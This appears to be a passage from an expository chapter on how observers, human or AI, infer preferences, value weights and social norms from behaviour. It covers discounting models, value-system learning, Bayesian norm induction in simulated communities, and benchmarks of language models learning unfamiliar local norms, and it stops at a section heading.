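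What she does also depends on how she expects to choose later. A *naive* discounter expects her later self to weigh things as she does now, while a *sophisticated* discounter knows that she will be tempted. If $U(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, both of them value an action by

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

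where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what she expects to do there. The naive discounter predicts $a'$ using the delay $d+1$, as if today's discounts would still apply. The sophisticated discounter predicts it using a delay of zero, which is how she will really choose when she gets there.

Suppose Maya is on such a map, $k$ is one, and she values lunch at the café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. The short route to the café takes seven steps and passes a doughnut shop after five. A detour of eight steps avoids the shop. When she sets out, the café is worth $10/8 = 1.25$ by the short route and $10/9 = 1.11$ by the detour, and the doughnut is worth $6/6 = 1$. A naive Maya therefore takes the short route. But at the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 3.3, so she goes in. A sophisticated Maya foresees that she would stop for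 a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the detour.

The Boltzmann formula turns these numbers into probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the naive Maya enters the doughnut shop with a probability of about 0.94. A Maya with the same tastes who doesn't discount enters with a probability of about 0.02, so seeing her go in multiplies the odds of the naive candidate over this one by about 50. A Maya who simply preferred doughnuts would also go to a doughnut shop, but probably to the other branch, which is nearer the start on Evans and colleagues' map.

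Evans and colleagues gave every setting a uniform prior within fixed limits, divided the continuous settings into small intervals and calculated the posterior for every combination. For the walk that ended at the doughnut shop, the remaining explanations were that the walker's choices were very noisy or that she was naive. Assuming she was naive puts a lower and an upper limit on how much she likes the café. She must value it more than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut.

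Inferences about beliefs and wants also depend on each other. The detour leads past the noodle shop, which is closed, so taking it is evidence of a taste for noodles only if the walker thought the shop was open.

In a third example, the observer sees three walks, two ending with doughnuts and one ending at the café. A model without temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it can explain the doughnuts as lapses and the café visit as a successful attempt to avoid one.

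### Do people explain the walks in the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with those of human subjects, because nobody can look up the true preferences of a figure on a map. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew which places were open, and saw two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the café. They rated several explanations of a new walk. The highest-rated explanation for the doughnut stop was that she had given in to temptation, and for the detour, that she was avoiding it.

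In the second experiment, 31 people explained the doughnut walk and 40 explained the detour in their own words, without seeing earlier walks or knowing what the walker knew. Most of their explanations corresponded to a setting in the program. Some thought, for example, that she hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she liked the second one better. The program and the subjects agreed on the three best explanations of each walk. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences, which makes sense because it explains a walk only if the appeal of the café and that of the doughnut are finely balanced.

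In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred that the walker preferred the café. This is weak evidence that the program matches human judgment, even though its own figure was close, at 59%. The majority was only 27 people, so the split would have been even if two of them had answered differently. The percentages also measure different things, the share of people who chose the café and the program's confidence in that answer. If every subject had been 59% confident in the café and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it.

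The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain each other's choices by beliefs and temptations as well as wants. They suggest the program contains some of the normative assumptions people share, but they can't show those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues say one priority for later work is to find a standard other than human judgement.

### A person who is still learning

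These candidates also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, which is unlikely if she is doing something new. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models a person who starts with no idea how good each action is and revises her estimates after every attempt. The observer runs a copy of this learning process for each candidate reward function and checks which copy's behaviour changes in the same way as hers.

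A learner's choices can reveal more about her preferences than an expert's. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows it doesn't matter which button she presses, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A learner who gets a banana and presses the same button again probably likes bananas. In a gridworld with 25 candidate reward functions, Giles and Chan found that learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy, and less informative when choices were careful.

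The observer has to know that the person is learning. When the observer didn't know this, the probability of the correct reward function barely rose above its initial 4%. An observer who knew the person was learning but was wrong about one detail of the learning rule usually did much better.

### Values as weights

So far, wants have been scores for particular places. A score for the café predicts where Maya will have lunch, but not whether she went for her health, for the animals or because it was cheap, so it doesn't help much in a situation without a café. A candidate can carry over to new situations if it scores each outcome on several values and gives each value a weight. A *value system* is a person's ranking or weighting of her values.

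In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) tested how well an observer could recover such weights in the *ultimatum game*. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the total.

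In their simulation, two numbers describe each proposer. One is how much more she cares about wealth than fairness, which determines the demand she would make if she followed only her values. The other is the weight $w$ that she gives to this demand, as opposed to the norm. She works out the norm from the replies she has received, taking the midpoint between the lowest demand that a responder rejected and the highest that one accepted. Her actual demand is

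$$d = w\, d_{\text{values}} + (1-w)\, d_{\text{norm}}$$

Here a person can trade off a norm against her values, which is only one way to model a rule that a group shares.

An observer can't work out both numbers from a single demand. Suppose the total is 1,000, the norm is 700 and she demands 600. Her values might favour 500 and have a weight of one half, or favour 550 and have a weight of two thirds. If the norm then drops to 640, she will demand 570 in the first case and 580 in the second, so the change in the norm lets the observer tell the two cases apart.

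Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tuned their simulated population to a dataset of 5,950 human demands and replies. The simulated proposers' first demand averaged 558, compared with 562 for people. By the tenth round they had become greedier than real proposers, demanding an average of 647 compared with 584. The observer knew the formula and tried 19,392 combinations of the two numbers for each proposer, keeping those that best fitted that proposer's demands. When the observer had seen only a few rounds, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, a single combination fitted best for 57.4% of proposers, and further rounds raised this only to about 60%. A proposer's estimate of the norm changes only when a reply sets a new extreme, so later rounds often give the observer no new information.

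Asking questions helped much more. In one method, the observer took the responder's place and accepted or rejected new demands to move the proposer's estimate of the norm. This raised the share of proposers with a single solution to 86.7%, but took an average of 8.2 extra rounds. The other method asked the proposer what she would demand next if a responder had given the opposite reply in a particular earlier round. This produced a single solution for 83.5% of proposers, with an average of 1.8 questions. Such questions are efficient for a simulated proposer with perfect recall, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that they may be very demanding for a person.

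These are best-case results, because the proposers followed exactly the formula that the observer assumed. Even so, the observer could not always tell how much someone cared about fairness.

### What does each value mean?

In that study, the researchers defined fairness as an equal split. Researchers have to choose which values to include before they can estimate their weights. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, treat identifying the relevant values as a separate task, which comes before estimating how each person ranks them and then combining a group's rankings. They doubt that actions alone are enough to infer values, because people are often unaware of their values, and a person who usually puts freedom above safety may do the opposite in a pandemic. They recommend also using the reasons people give for particular choices, and asking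 for those reasons when an estimate looks wrong. The estimate may be wrong because the original list omits something the person cares about.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of value names and learns what each value means in a particular setting. Its example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to her. The weights depend on the units. If we measured efficiency in minutes instead of hours, her weight for it would have to be 60 times smaller to describe the same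 preferences.

The method first learns a reward function for each value. Experts compare pairs of behaviours on one value at a time and state how much better one is than the other. They need to state the size of the difference because knowing only that one route is faster isn't enough to judge whether the time saved outweighs the extra fuel. The method then estimates how much weight each person gives to each value, adjusting the weights until the predicted behaviour matches the person's observed behaviour.

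Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations. In the first, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at any risk to themselves. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones, and the model predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences between pairs of behaviours. In the second, drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong, giving sustainability a weight of about 0.15 for a driver who didn't care about it. Faster roads in this simulation also used less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency nearly always favoured the same route, and different weights produced identical driving.

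This matters because one attraction of such models is that people can read them. A navigation system could predict every turn this driver makes and still be wrong to tell her that it chose a route partly because she cares about the environment. The method also had an advantage in the tests, because it was given the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of their journeys.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups. The model assumes that everyone shares one meaning for each value, and it clusters people who give the values similar weights. For pairs of behaviours, each person judges which better fits each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm alternates between assigning people to the cluster that best predicts their answers and revising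 the meanings and weights. It is designed to favour a few distinct clusters over many similar ones.

In a firefighter simulation with 15 agents and five true value systems, the algorithm usually found four clusters, which predicted 96.8% of the agents' overall preferences. In a driving simulation, where a car had to weigh reaching its destination against safety and comfort, the algorithm found four to six clusters for 14 true value systems and predicted 90.8% of overall preferences. But the meaning it learned for comfort matched the agents' own judgements only 75% of the time. An algorithm can therefore predict overall preferences well even if the individual values it learns don't fully match their labels.

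Both papers assume that people agree on what each value means, that they choose almost entirely by their values, and that a weighted sum describes how they combine those values. Maya's colleagues might not agree on whether leaving the last biscuit is considerate, though they may well agree on what comfort means in a car.

### Learning the human model from examples

All these models contain only the biases and values that somebody thought to include. Suppose a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A person would guess that she underestimated the work. A system whose only candidate bias was a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, which investigates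 whether a system could instead learn its model of the human from data.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that an observer can't infer both what a person wants and how she plans from her behavior without making assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This doesn't rule out the possibility that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, so they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks.

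The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known, the system can adjust the network until its output matches the person's behaviour. It can then hold the trained network fixed and adjust the rewards until the output matches her behaviour on a new map. The version with known rewards trained the network on 7,000 maps and inferred the rewards on another 1,000. The version without known rewards first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, so that it started out near-optimal, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

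The test subjects were simulated walkers. One was optimal, one was a naive discounter, one was a sophisticated discounter, one considered only nearby rewards, one was overconfident about where its steps would take it, and one was underconfident about this. Each also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues inferred each walker's rewards, planned optimally for those rewards, and measured the share of the available true reward that the plan would collect. The table shows averages of their results.

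| Human model | Six walkers without noise | Six noisy walkers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and then adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Optimal planner, calculated without a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

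Learning the human model worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. But without the near-optimal start, the second method collected only about 3% of the available reward, as we would expect if nothing ruled out the reversed account of what the walker wanted.

As the last row shows, calculating the optimal plan directly gave better results than either learned planner for all six walkers without noise, including the five with biases. A biased walker often still reaches the best square, and an observer who knows which square is best knows most of what matters. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for the walkers without noise, but with noisy walkers the direct calculation earned only about half as much reward as the learned planners. Real people make random mistakes as well as systematic ones, so the paper's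 conclusion seems too pessimistic about learning, although a direct calculation that allowed for noise might do better still.

The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as the paper acknowledges. Someone may be very good at finding her way around a city but hopeless at estimating how long writing a paper will take.

### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* describes how to infer rewards without building a planner. The training data cover many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task. A second uses this summary to predict the reward in any given situation. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and labelled rewards.

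The best prediction by this measure is the average reward over all the tasks in which people would have behaved like this. A policy that maximises this average also has the best expected result, given the uncertainty about the task. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method therefore does as well as any method could from the same behaviour. But the average doesn't show which possibilities went into it. If most people who behave like Maya accept the norm and a few are shy, the method returns an average of the two groups' rewards, which may not describe either group.

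In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the rewards the method inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. On Shah and colleagues' maps, the method recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of walker, and always did at least as well as the planner trained on known rewards.

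The method needs a lot of labelled data. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations. When the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, policies for the pick-up task closed 78% of the distance with the full data but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. Where the labels didn't cover every situation a policy might reach, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

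The method replaces an explicit human model with the assumption that the people it is later used on will behave and want things in the same way as the people in the training data. Somebody must also supply the true rewards, which is easy for a simulated robot because a programmer chose its goal. To train the kitchen assistant, somebody would have to record many people beside plates of biscuits and state what each of them really wanted. Those labels would contain the normative assumptions, and more data labelled in the same way would not correct any mistakes in them.

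## How are social norms written as candidate models?

Maya's behaviour at the plate does not show whether she accepts a norm or is shy. But a norm would also apply to her colleagues, and they are unlikely to all be shy. An observer that assumes the colleagues share norms can treat everyone's behaviour as evidence about the same rule, if the rule is precise enough to check against what they do.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, write social norms as rules for a simulated community of agents that eat apples. An agent gains one point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Parts of the map belong to particular agents, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Agents are physically able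 to take a neighbour's apples or leave the river dirty.

### From a rule to a function

In this framework, a norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. The history consists of the situations the agent has been in and what it did in each.

A *prohibition* has two parts, a type of action and a forbidden result. An agent violates it whenever an action of that type produces that result. For example, the action might be moving to a square, and the forbidden result might be standing on a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. Maya's norm fits this form if the action is taking a biscuit and the forbidden result is an empty plate. It then forbids taking a biscuit only when one is left, as it should in Sen's case of the dinner guest.

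An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. "Clean the river when it is over 30% polluted" becomes

$$\langle\, \text{dirt} > 0.3 \text{ and looks like a cleaner},\;\; \text{has cleaned the river},\;\; 20 \text{ steps} \,\rangle$$

If pollution passes 30% at step 100, a cleaner who reaches the river at step 115 has complied. A cleaner who is still eating apples at step 120 has violated the norm, and the function returns 1. The function returns 0 for a farmer who ignores the river throughout, because the trigger applies only to cleaners.

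Oldenburg and Tan point out that we could rewrite any prohibition as an obligation and vice versa, but the two forms give an observer different amounts of evidence. Anyone near a neighbour's apples shows at every step whether they respect the ban on taking them. An observer can see whether people follow the rule to clean the river only when the river is dirty, and only by watching the cleaners.

To get from a rule to a prediction, we need to know how it affects behaviour. A *Markov game* is a standard model of several agents who act in a shared world, each with its own reward function. Oldenburg and Tan's *norm-augmented Markov game* also gives each agent a probability for every possible norm and a cost for violating it. If $\nu$ is a norm, $C(\nu)$ the cost of violating it and $h$ the agent's history, then the agent acts on the reward

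$$R'(h) = R(h) - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu \mid h)\, C(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $R$ is what the agent wants for itself, and the sum is the penalty it expects for breaking rules. In the experiments, violating a prohibition carried a one-point penalty, so stealing an apple gained nothing for an agent that was certain of the ban. Obligations need more planning because they can take many steps to fulfil. When something triggers one, the agent stops collecting apples and heads for the goal, still respecting the prohibitions on the way.

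### Why self-denial is evidence

Following a norm is stronger evidence that the norm exists when the person gives up more to follow it. Suppose taking the last biscuit is worth 2 to Maya, leaving it is worth 0, and breaking a norm against taking it is worth −4. By the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, she leaves the biscuit with a probability of 0.12 if there is no norm and 0.88 if there is one. Seeing her leave it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by about 7.4. If she were indifferent to biscuits, the two probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.98, and the same observation would only double the odds.

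This calculation requires the observer to know what people want, so the inference also depends on a normative assumption. If the observer wrongly assumes that everybody likes biscuits, an office full of people on diets will look like one with a strict rule about biscuits.

Observing several people makes some rival explanations less likely. If three colleagues who like biscuits as much as Maya all leave the last one, the odds of a norm rise by a factor of about 400, because a private quirk of Maya's would not explain what the others do. A shared taste still could, for example if the last biscuit is always stale. Enforcement is better evidence against that explanation, because people rarely scold a colleague for eating a stale biscuit.

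In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether people reason this way. They showed 200 Americans a story in which Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who was watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist after Bailey left the tray, but more likely again if Casey asked Bailey to return it. A second story, about dropping litter, produced the same pattern.

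Tan and Ong compared these judgements with several Bayesian models, which they calibrated on other participants' answers. The model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do had a correlation of 0.94 with the judgements about trays and 0.93 with those about litter. A model with norms but no desires had correlations of 0.38 and 0.46. A model with desires but no norms did as well as the full model for trays (0.94) but worse for litter (0.77). The litter story is probably the better test, because the norm and the desire conflict in it. Participants also thought that people would be more likely to *want* to return a tray if there were a norm of doing so, so the reward function and the norms may not be as separate as they are in the formula above.

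An observer can also look for norms without probabilities. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method that infers an agent's goal, generates the other plans that would have achieved it, and lists everything in them that the agent avoided. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never pass through London, although they could, a ban on passing through London becomes a candidate norm. In the basic version, one traveller who breaks the ban removes it from the list. An extended version counts the cases for and against each norm and keeps those whose ratio passes a threshold. Neither version considers what the alternatives cost, as Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge, so both would also infer a ban if flights through London were merely expensive. The Bayesian calculation avoids this mistake if the observer knows the prices.

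### Scoring each norm against no norm

Bayes' rule, as we have used it so far, makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one, which is correct only if exactly one of them is true. Norms are not exclusive in this way. An office can have a rule against taking the last biscuit and another against eating in meetings, and evidence for one shouldn't count against the other. We can avoid the problem by comparing each candidate norm $\nu$ only with the hypothesis $\nu_0$ that there is no norm:

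$$\frac{P(\nu \mid D)}{P(\nu_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\nu)}{P(\nu_0)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \nu)}{P(D \mid \nu_0)}$$

The left side is the odds after the evidence. Any number of norms can have high odds at once.

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied this method to real events. GDELT is a database that software compiles from news reports. From one year of it, starting in June 2018, they extracted 513,906 sequences of related events between pairs of governments. Each event belongs to one of 20 types, such as "consult", "threaten" or "provide aid". Each candidate norm was an obligation or a prohibition on one type of event. There were 40 unconditional candidates and 1,600 conditional ones, which were triggered by an earlier event of a given type and applied either to the country that performed it or to the other country.

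For the no-norm hypothesis, Murali and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts each event from all earlier events in the sequence. A norm changes these predictions. A country subject to the norm complies with a certain probability, and if it doesn't, the other country disapproves with a certain probability. The researchers estimated both probabilities for each norm by counting cases in the data. For every sequence, they added the log-likelihood ratio to the norm's score.

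The method favoured 173 of the 1,640 candidate norms over the no-norm hypothesis. Of these, 154 were conditional obligations, 16 were conditional prohibitions and three were unconditional obligations. The highest-scoring norm was an unconditional obligation to consult the other country, followed by an obligation to consult a country that has just consulted you. To test the top norm, the researchers generated 58 artificial datasets from the no-norm model. Adding the norm worsened the fit to all 58 but improved the fit to the real data.

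The top norm therefore captures a pattern that the no-norm model misses, but the pattern may not be a norm. Countries complied with the supposed duty to consult in only 22.5% of cases, and about 1% of violations drew any disapproval. If the logarithms are natural, the norm's log odds of 75,355 amount to an average factor of only about 1.16 per sequence. Even a slight regularity scores very highly over half a million sequences. A rule with an adjustable compliance rate can also describe a habit as easily as a duty, and governments that are already talking tend to keep talking.

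Murali and colleagues discuss this distinction between normal and normative behaviour. Every norm they found had some sanctions, which they take as a reason to think the norms are real, though they call for social scientists to check them. But their model counts any later act of disapproval, rejection or reduced relations as a sanction, and countries have many other reasons to disapprove of each other.

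### Learning the rules of a small community

A simulation avoids this uncertainty because the researchers know which norms are real. Oldenburg and Tan put a newcomer among three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian) who followed up to five norms. The newcomer considered 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and gave each a starting probability of 5%. Many were variants of each other, such as "clean the river" with thresholds from 30% to 60%, and some were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing north.

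To keep the inference manageable, the newcomer assumed that everybody followed the same norms and was certain of them, so it did not have to work out what each neighbour believed the norms were. These assumptions can be wrong, since a neighbour may also be learning, but they let the newcomer combine everyone's behaviour into one estimate.

The newcomer also updated its belief in each norm separately. For each one, it calculated how the other agents would plan if that were the only norm, then used the Boltzmann formula to find the probability of what they actually did. In principle, it should have compared sets of norms, because several can be in force at once, but 68 candidates form about 300 billion billion sets.

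On average, the newcomer became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error, without a model of the rules, need millions. But the newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody followed, where accepting a norm means giving it a probability of at least 95%. Each cell in the table shows *precision*, the share of accepted norms that were real, and then *recall*, the share of real norms that were accepted.

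| Steps observed | One real norm | Two real norms | Three real norms | Four real norms | Five real norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15% / 9% | 19% / 27% | 24% / 37% | 35% / 36% | 47% / 25% |
| 150 | 8% / 40% | 14% / 59% | 21% / 63% | 28% / 67% | 43% / 57% |
| 225 | 6% / 54% | 13% / 76% | 18% / 77% | 24% / 77% | 34% / 79% |
| 300 | 6% / 57% | 12% / 82% | 18% / 83% | 22% / 83% | 32% / 83% |

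When there were five real norms, the newcomer ended up accepting about four of them and roughly nine false ones. More observation made it less precise, because it accepted false norms faster than real ones.

Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner who goes to the river at 45% pollution might be following a rule with a threshold of 30%, 35% or 40%. Once we are confident of the 30% rule, it accounts for the cleaning, and we have no further reason to believe in the others. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The newcomer couldn't do this because it judged each norm as if the others did not exist. It therefore counted the cleaning as full evidence for every rule that predicted it.

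The newcomer also inferred some rules by accident. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaner kept the river cleaner than that and so nobody ever moved in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled" prohibition and suggest that a better learner would notice when people had no opportunity to break a rule.

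The newcomer also missed a real norm. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but it had to chase the cleaner around the map to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it took the failures as evidence that there was no such duty. When a colleague runs for a train and misses it, people don't usually conclude that she had no reason to catch it. To reason the same way, the newcomer would have needed a model of how agents can try to do something and fail.

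These errors can persist if the learners act on what they infer. In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones took their place. A ban on picking apples where few were growing survived when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group's obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a young agent had only one older agent to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to obey every ten steps and often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left others with even less to observe.

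When three learners started with no norms, they eventually agreed on some, but many served no purpose. One of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east. Once everyone obeys an accidental rule, it is a norm of the group, and further observation will confirm it.

### What language models already know

A language model has read a vast amount about how people behave, so it does not start from a list of 68 rules. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured how much language models have learned about norms. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average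 rating of each scenario.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average participant rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than the ratings of any of the 555 participants did. When rounded to whole numbers, as participants' ratings had to be, its estimates were closer to the average than those of all but two participants. Three later models, also with rounding, were closer than between 96% and 99% of participants.

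The comparison is biased in the models' favour because they had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who knows that most people disapprove of swearing in a bar may still think it is fine. Strimling and colleagues argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they believe the shared standard is. That is plausible, but nobody knows how well the same people would have predicted the average if asked.

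The models also made similar mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four also rated mumbling at the movies too low, though it is arguably more polite there than talking at normal volume. Comparing one model's answers with another's would often fail to reveal these shared errors.

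This knowledge would help the kitchen assistant, since a language model trained on text about biscuits and manners could give the last-biscuit rule a high prior probability. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models as a source of priors over norms. But the assistant can't learn from the average opinion of Americans whether Maya's office has its own rule, such as that the last biscuit belongs to whoever made the tea.

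### Norms that nobody has written about

To test whether language models can learn such local rules, researchers have to invent norms that the models can't have read about. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 50 of them. In one, everyone must leave by the left-hand door. In others, people may move only on even-numbered turns, must queue in a zigzag, or must sit in the area assigned to their shirt colour.

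A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, library or similar place with several other agents, pursuing its own goals. Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on that agent. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze its final belief and test it in new episodes, in the same place and in a different one. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its task without any violations.

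| Newcomer | Success, same place | Success, different place | Task completion, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it. The human figure covers only 25 of the norms, and it takes the best of about four people's results on each, so a typical person probably scored lower.

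The models' beliefs improved most after they were penalised themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must keep away from members of other groups. During that time other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalised, but the model gave it up only when it was penalised itself. Every violation in NormGym draws a red cross, so a learner that knew this and scored its candidates explicitly could have rejected the belief after seeing one contradicting move go unpenalised.

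The prompts may explain part of this. They included a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour, so evidence of what was allowed soon disappeared. But that can't fully explain this episode, because there were about three contradicting moves per step, so about 30 would have been in the prompt at any time.

Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate on new norms of the same general kind rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

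Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, made the evidence harder to interpret. Their newcomer, a small language model, answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or using the invented word "plok" for "therefore". Otherwise they reply only "No response". There are 48 such norms. The newcomer has 50 questions to learn one, mostly observing at first and mostly taking part later.

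A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten discussions almost never learned the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues added a second model that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. In the simplest version, it made each message resemble the other agents' messages. In others, it first wrote down its guess at the norm. With these additions, newcomers followed norms about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time on average, but followed norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Some failures on the exact-number norms may come from trouble with counting rather than with recognising the rule, and unlike NormGym, this experiment doesn't clearly separate the two.

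The researchers then gave individual agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the rule the editing model inferred also required a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish" in every message. Editing models that were also given information about which of the newcomer's messages the others had rejected copied somewhat less.

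In a further test, newcomers had only 200 words per message, so copying habits such as opening with a sonnet left less room for everything else. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a clear downside, but the newcomers kept copying. With the best editing model, their accuracy on the questions and their compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without recognising which parts of it a group enforces. That seems too general. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had mastered. It still succeeded every time on six of them, and never mistook the habit for the norm. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues tested a stronger model on norms it found easy, and a red cross is a much clearer signal than a refusal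 to talk.

Wynn and colleagues' newcomers would have benefited from observing that one agent could leave out the star and still take part in the discussion. In the odds method, this omission counts against a norm of including stars because it is unlikely if the norm exists. But Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer could use such evidence only because somebody had given it the list of possible norms and told it what its neighbours wanted, whereas the language models had to think of the possible norms themselves.

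## How are competing candidate models compared?

Once we have a list of candidate models, we can score them against what people do. Suppose the kitchen assistant has a record of 20 afternoons. On ten of them, several biscuits remained when Maya came in, and she took one on nine of those days. On the other ten, only one biscuit remained, and she took it once.

Under Candidate A, she is indifferent to biscuits and takes one on any day with probability 0.5. Under both Candidate B (the norm) and Candidate C (the shyness she regrets), she takes one with probability 0.9 when several are left and 0.1 when only one is left.

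### From probabilities to odds

If what Maya does one day doesn't affect what she does the next, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities for each day:

$$P(D \mid A) = 0.5^{20} \approx 0.00000095 \qquad P(D \mid B) = (0.9^9 \times 0.1)^2 \approx 0.0015$$

The second figure is a square because there are two kinds of day, and for each kind B gives a probability of 0.9 to what she did on each of nine days and 0.1 to what she did on the tenth. Both figures are small because any particular sequence of 20 choices is unlikely, but the record is about 1,570 times more probable under B than under A.

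This ratio is the *Bayes factor*. We multiply it by the odds we gave the two candidates beforehand to get the *posterior odds*. An assistant that first thought A was ten times as likely as B would end up with odds of about 157 to 1 in favour of B. But a large Bayes factor shows only that B is better than A, and a candidate that nobody listed might be better than both.

### The price of flexibility

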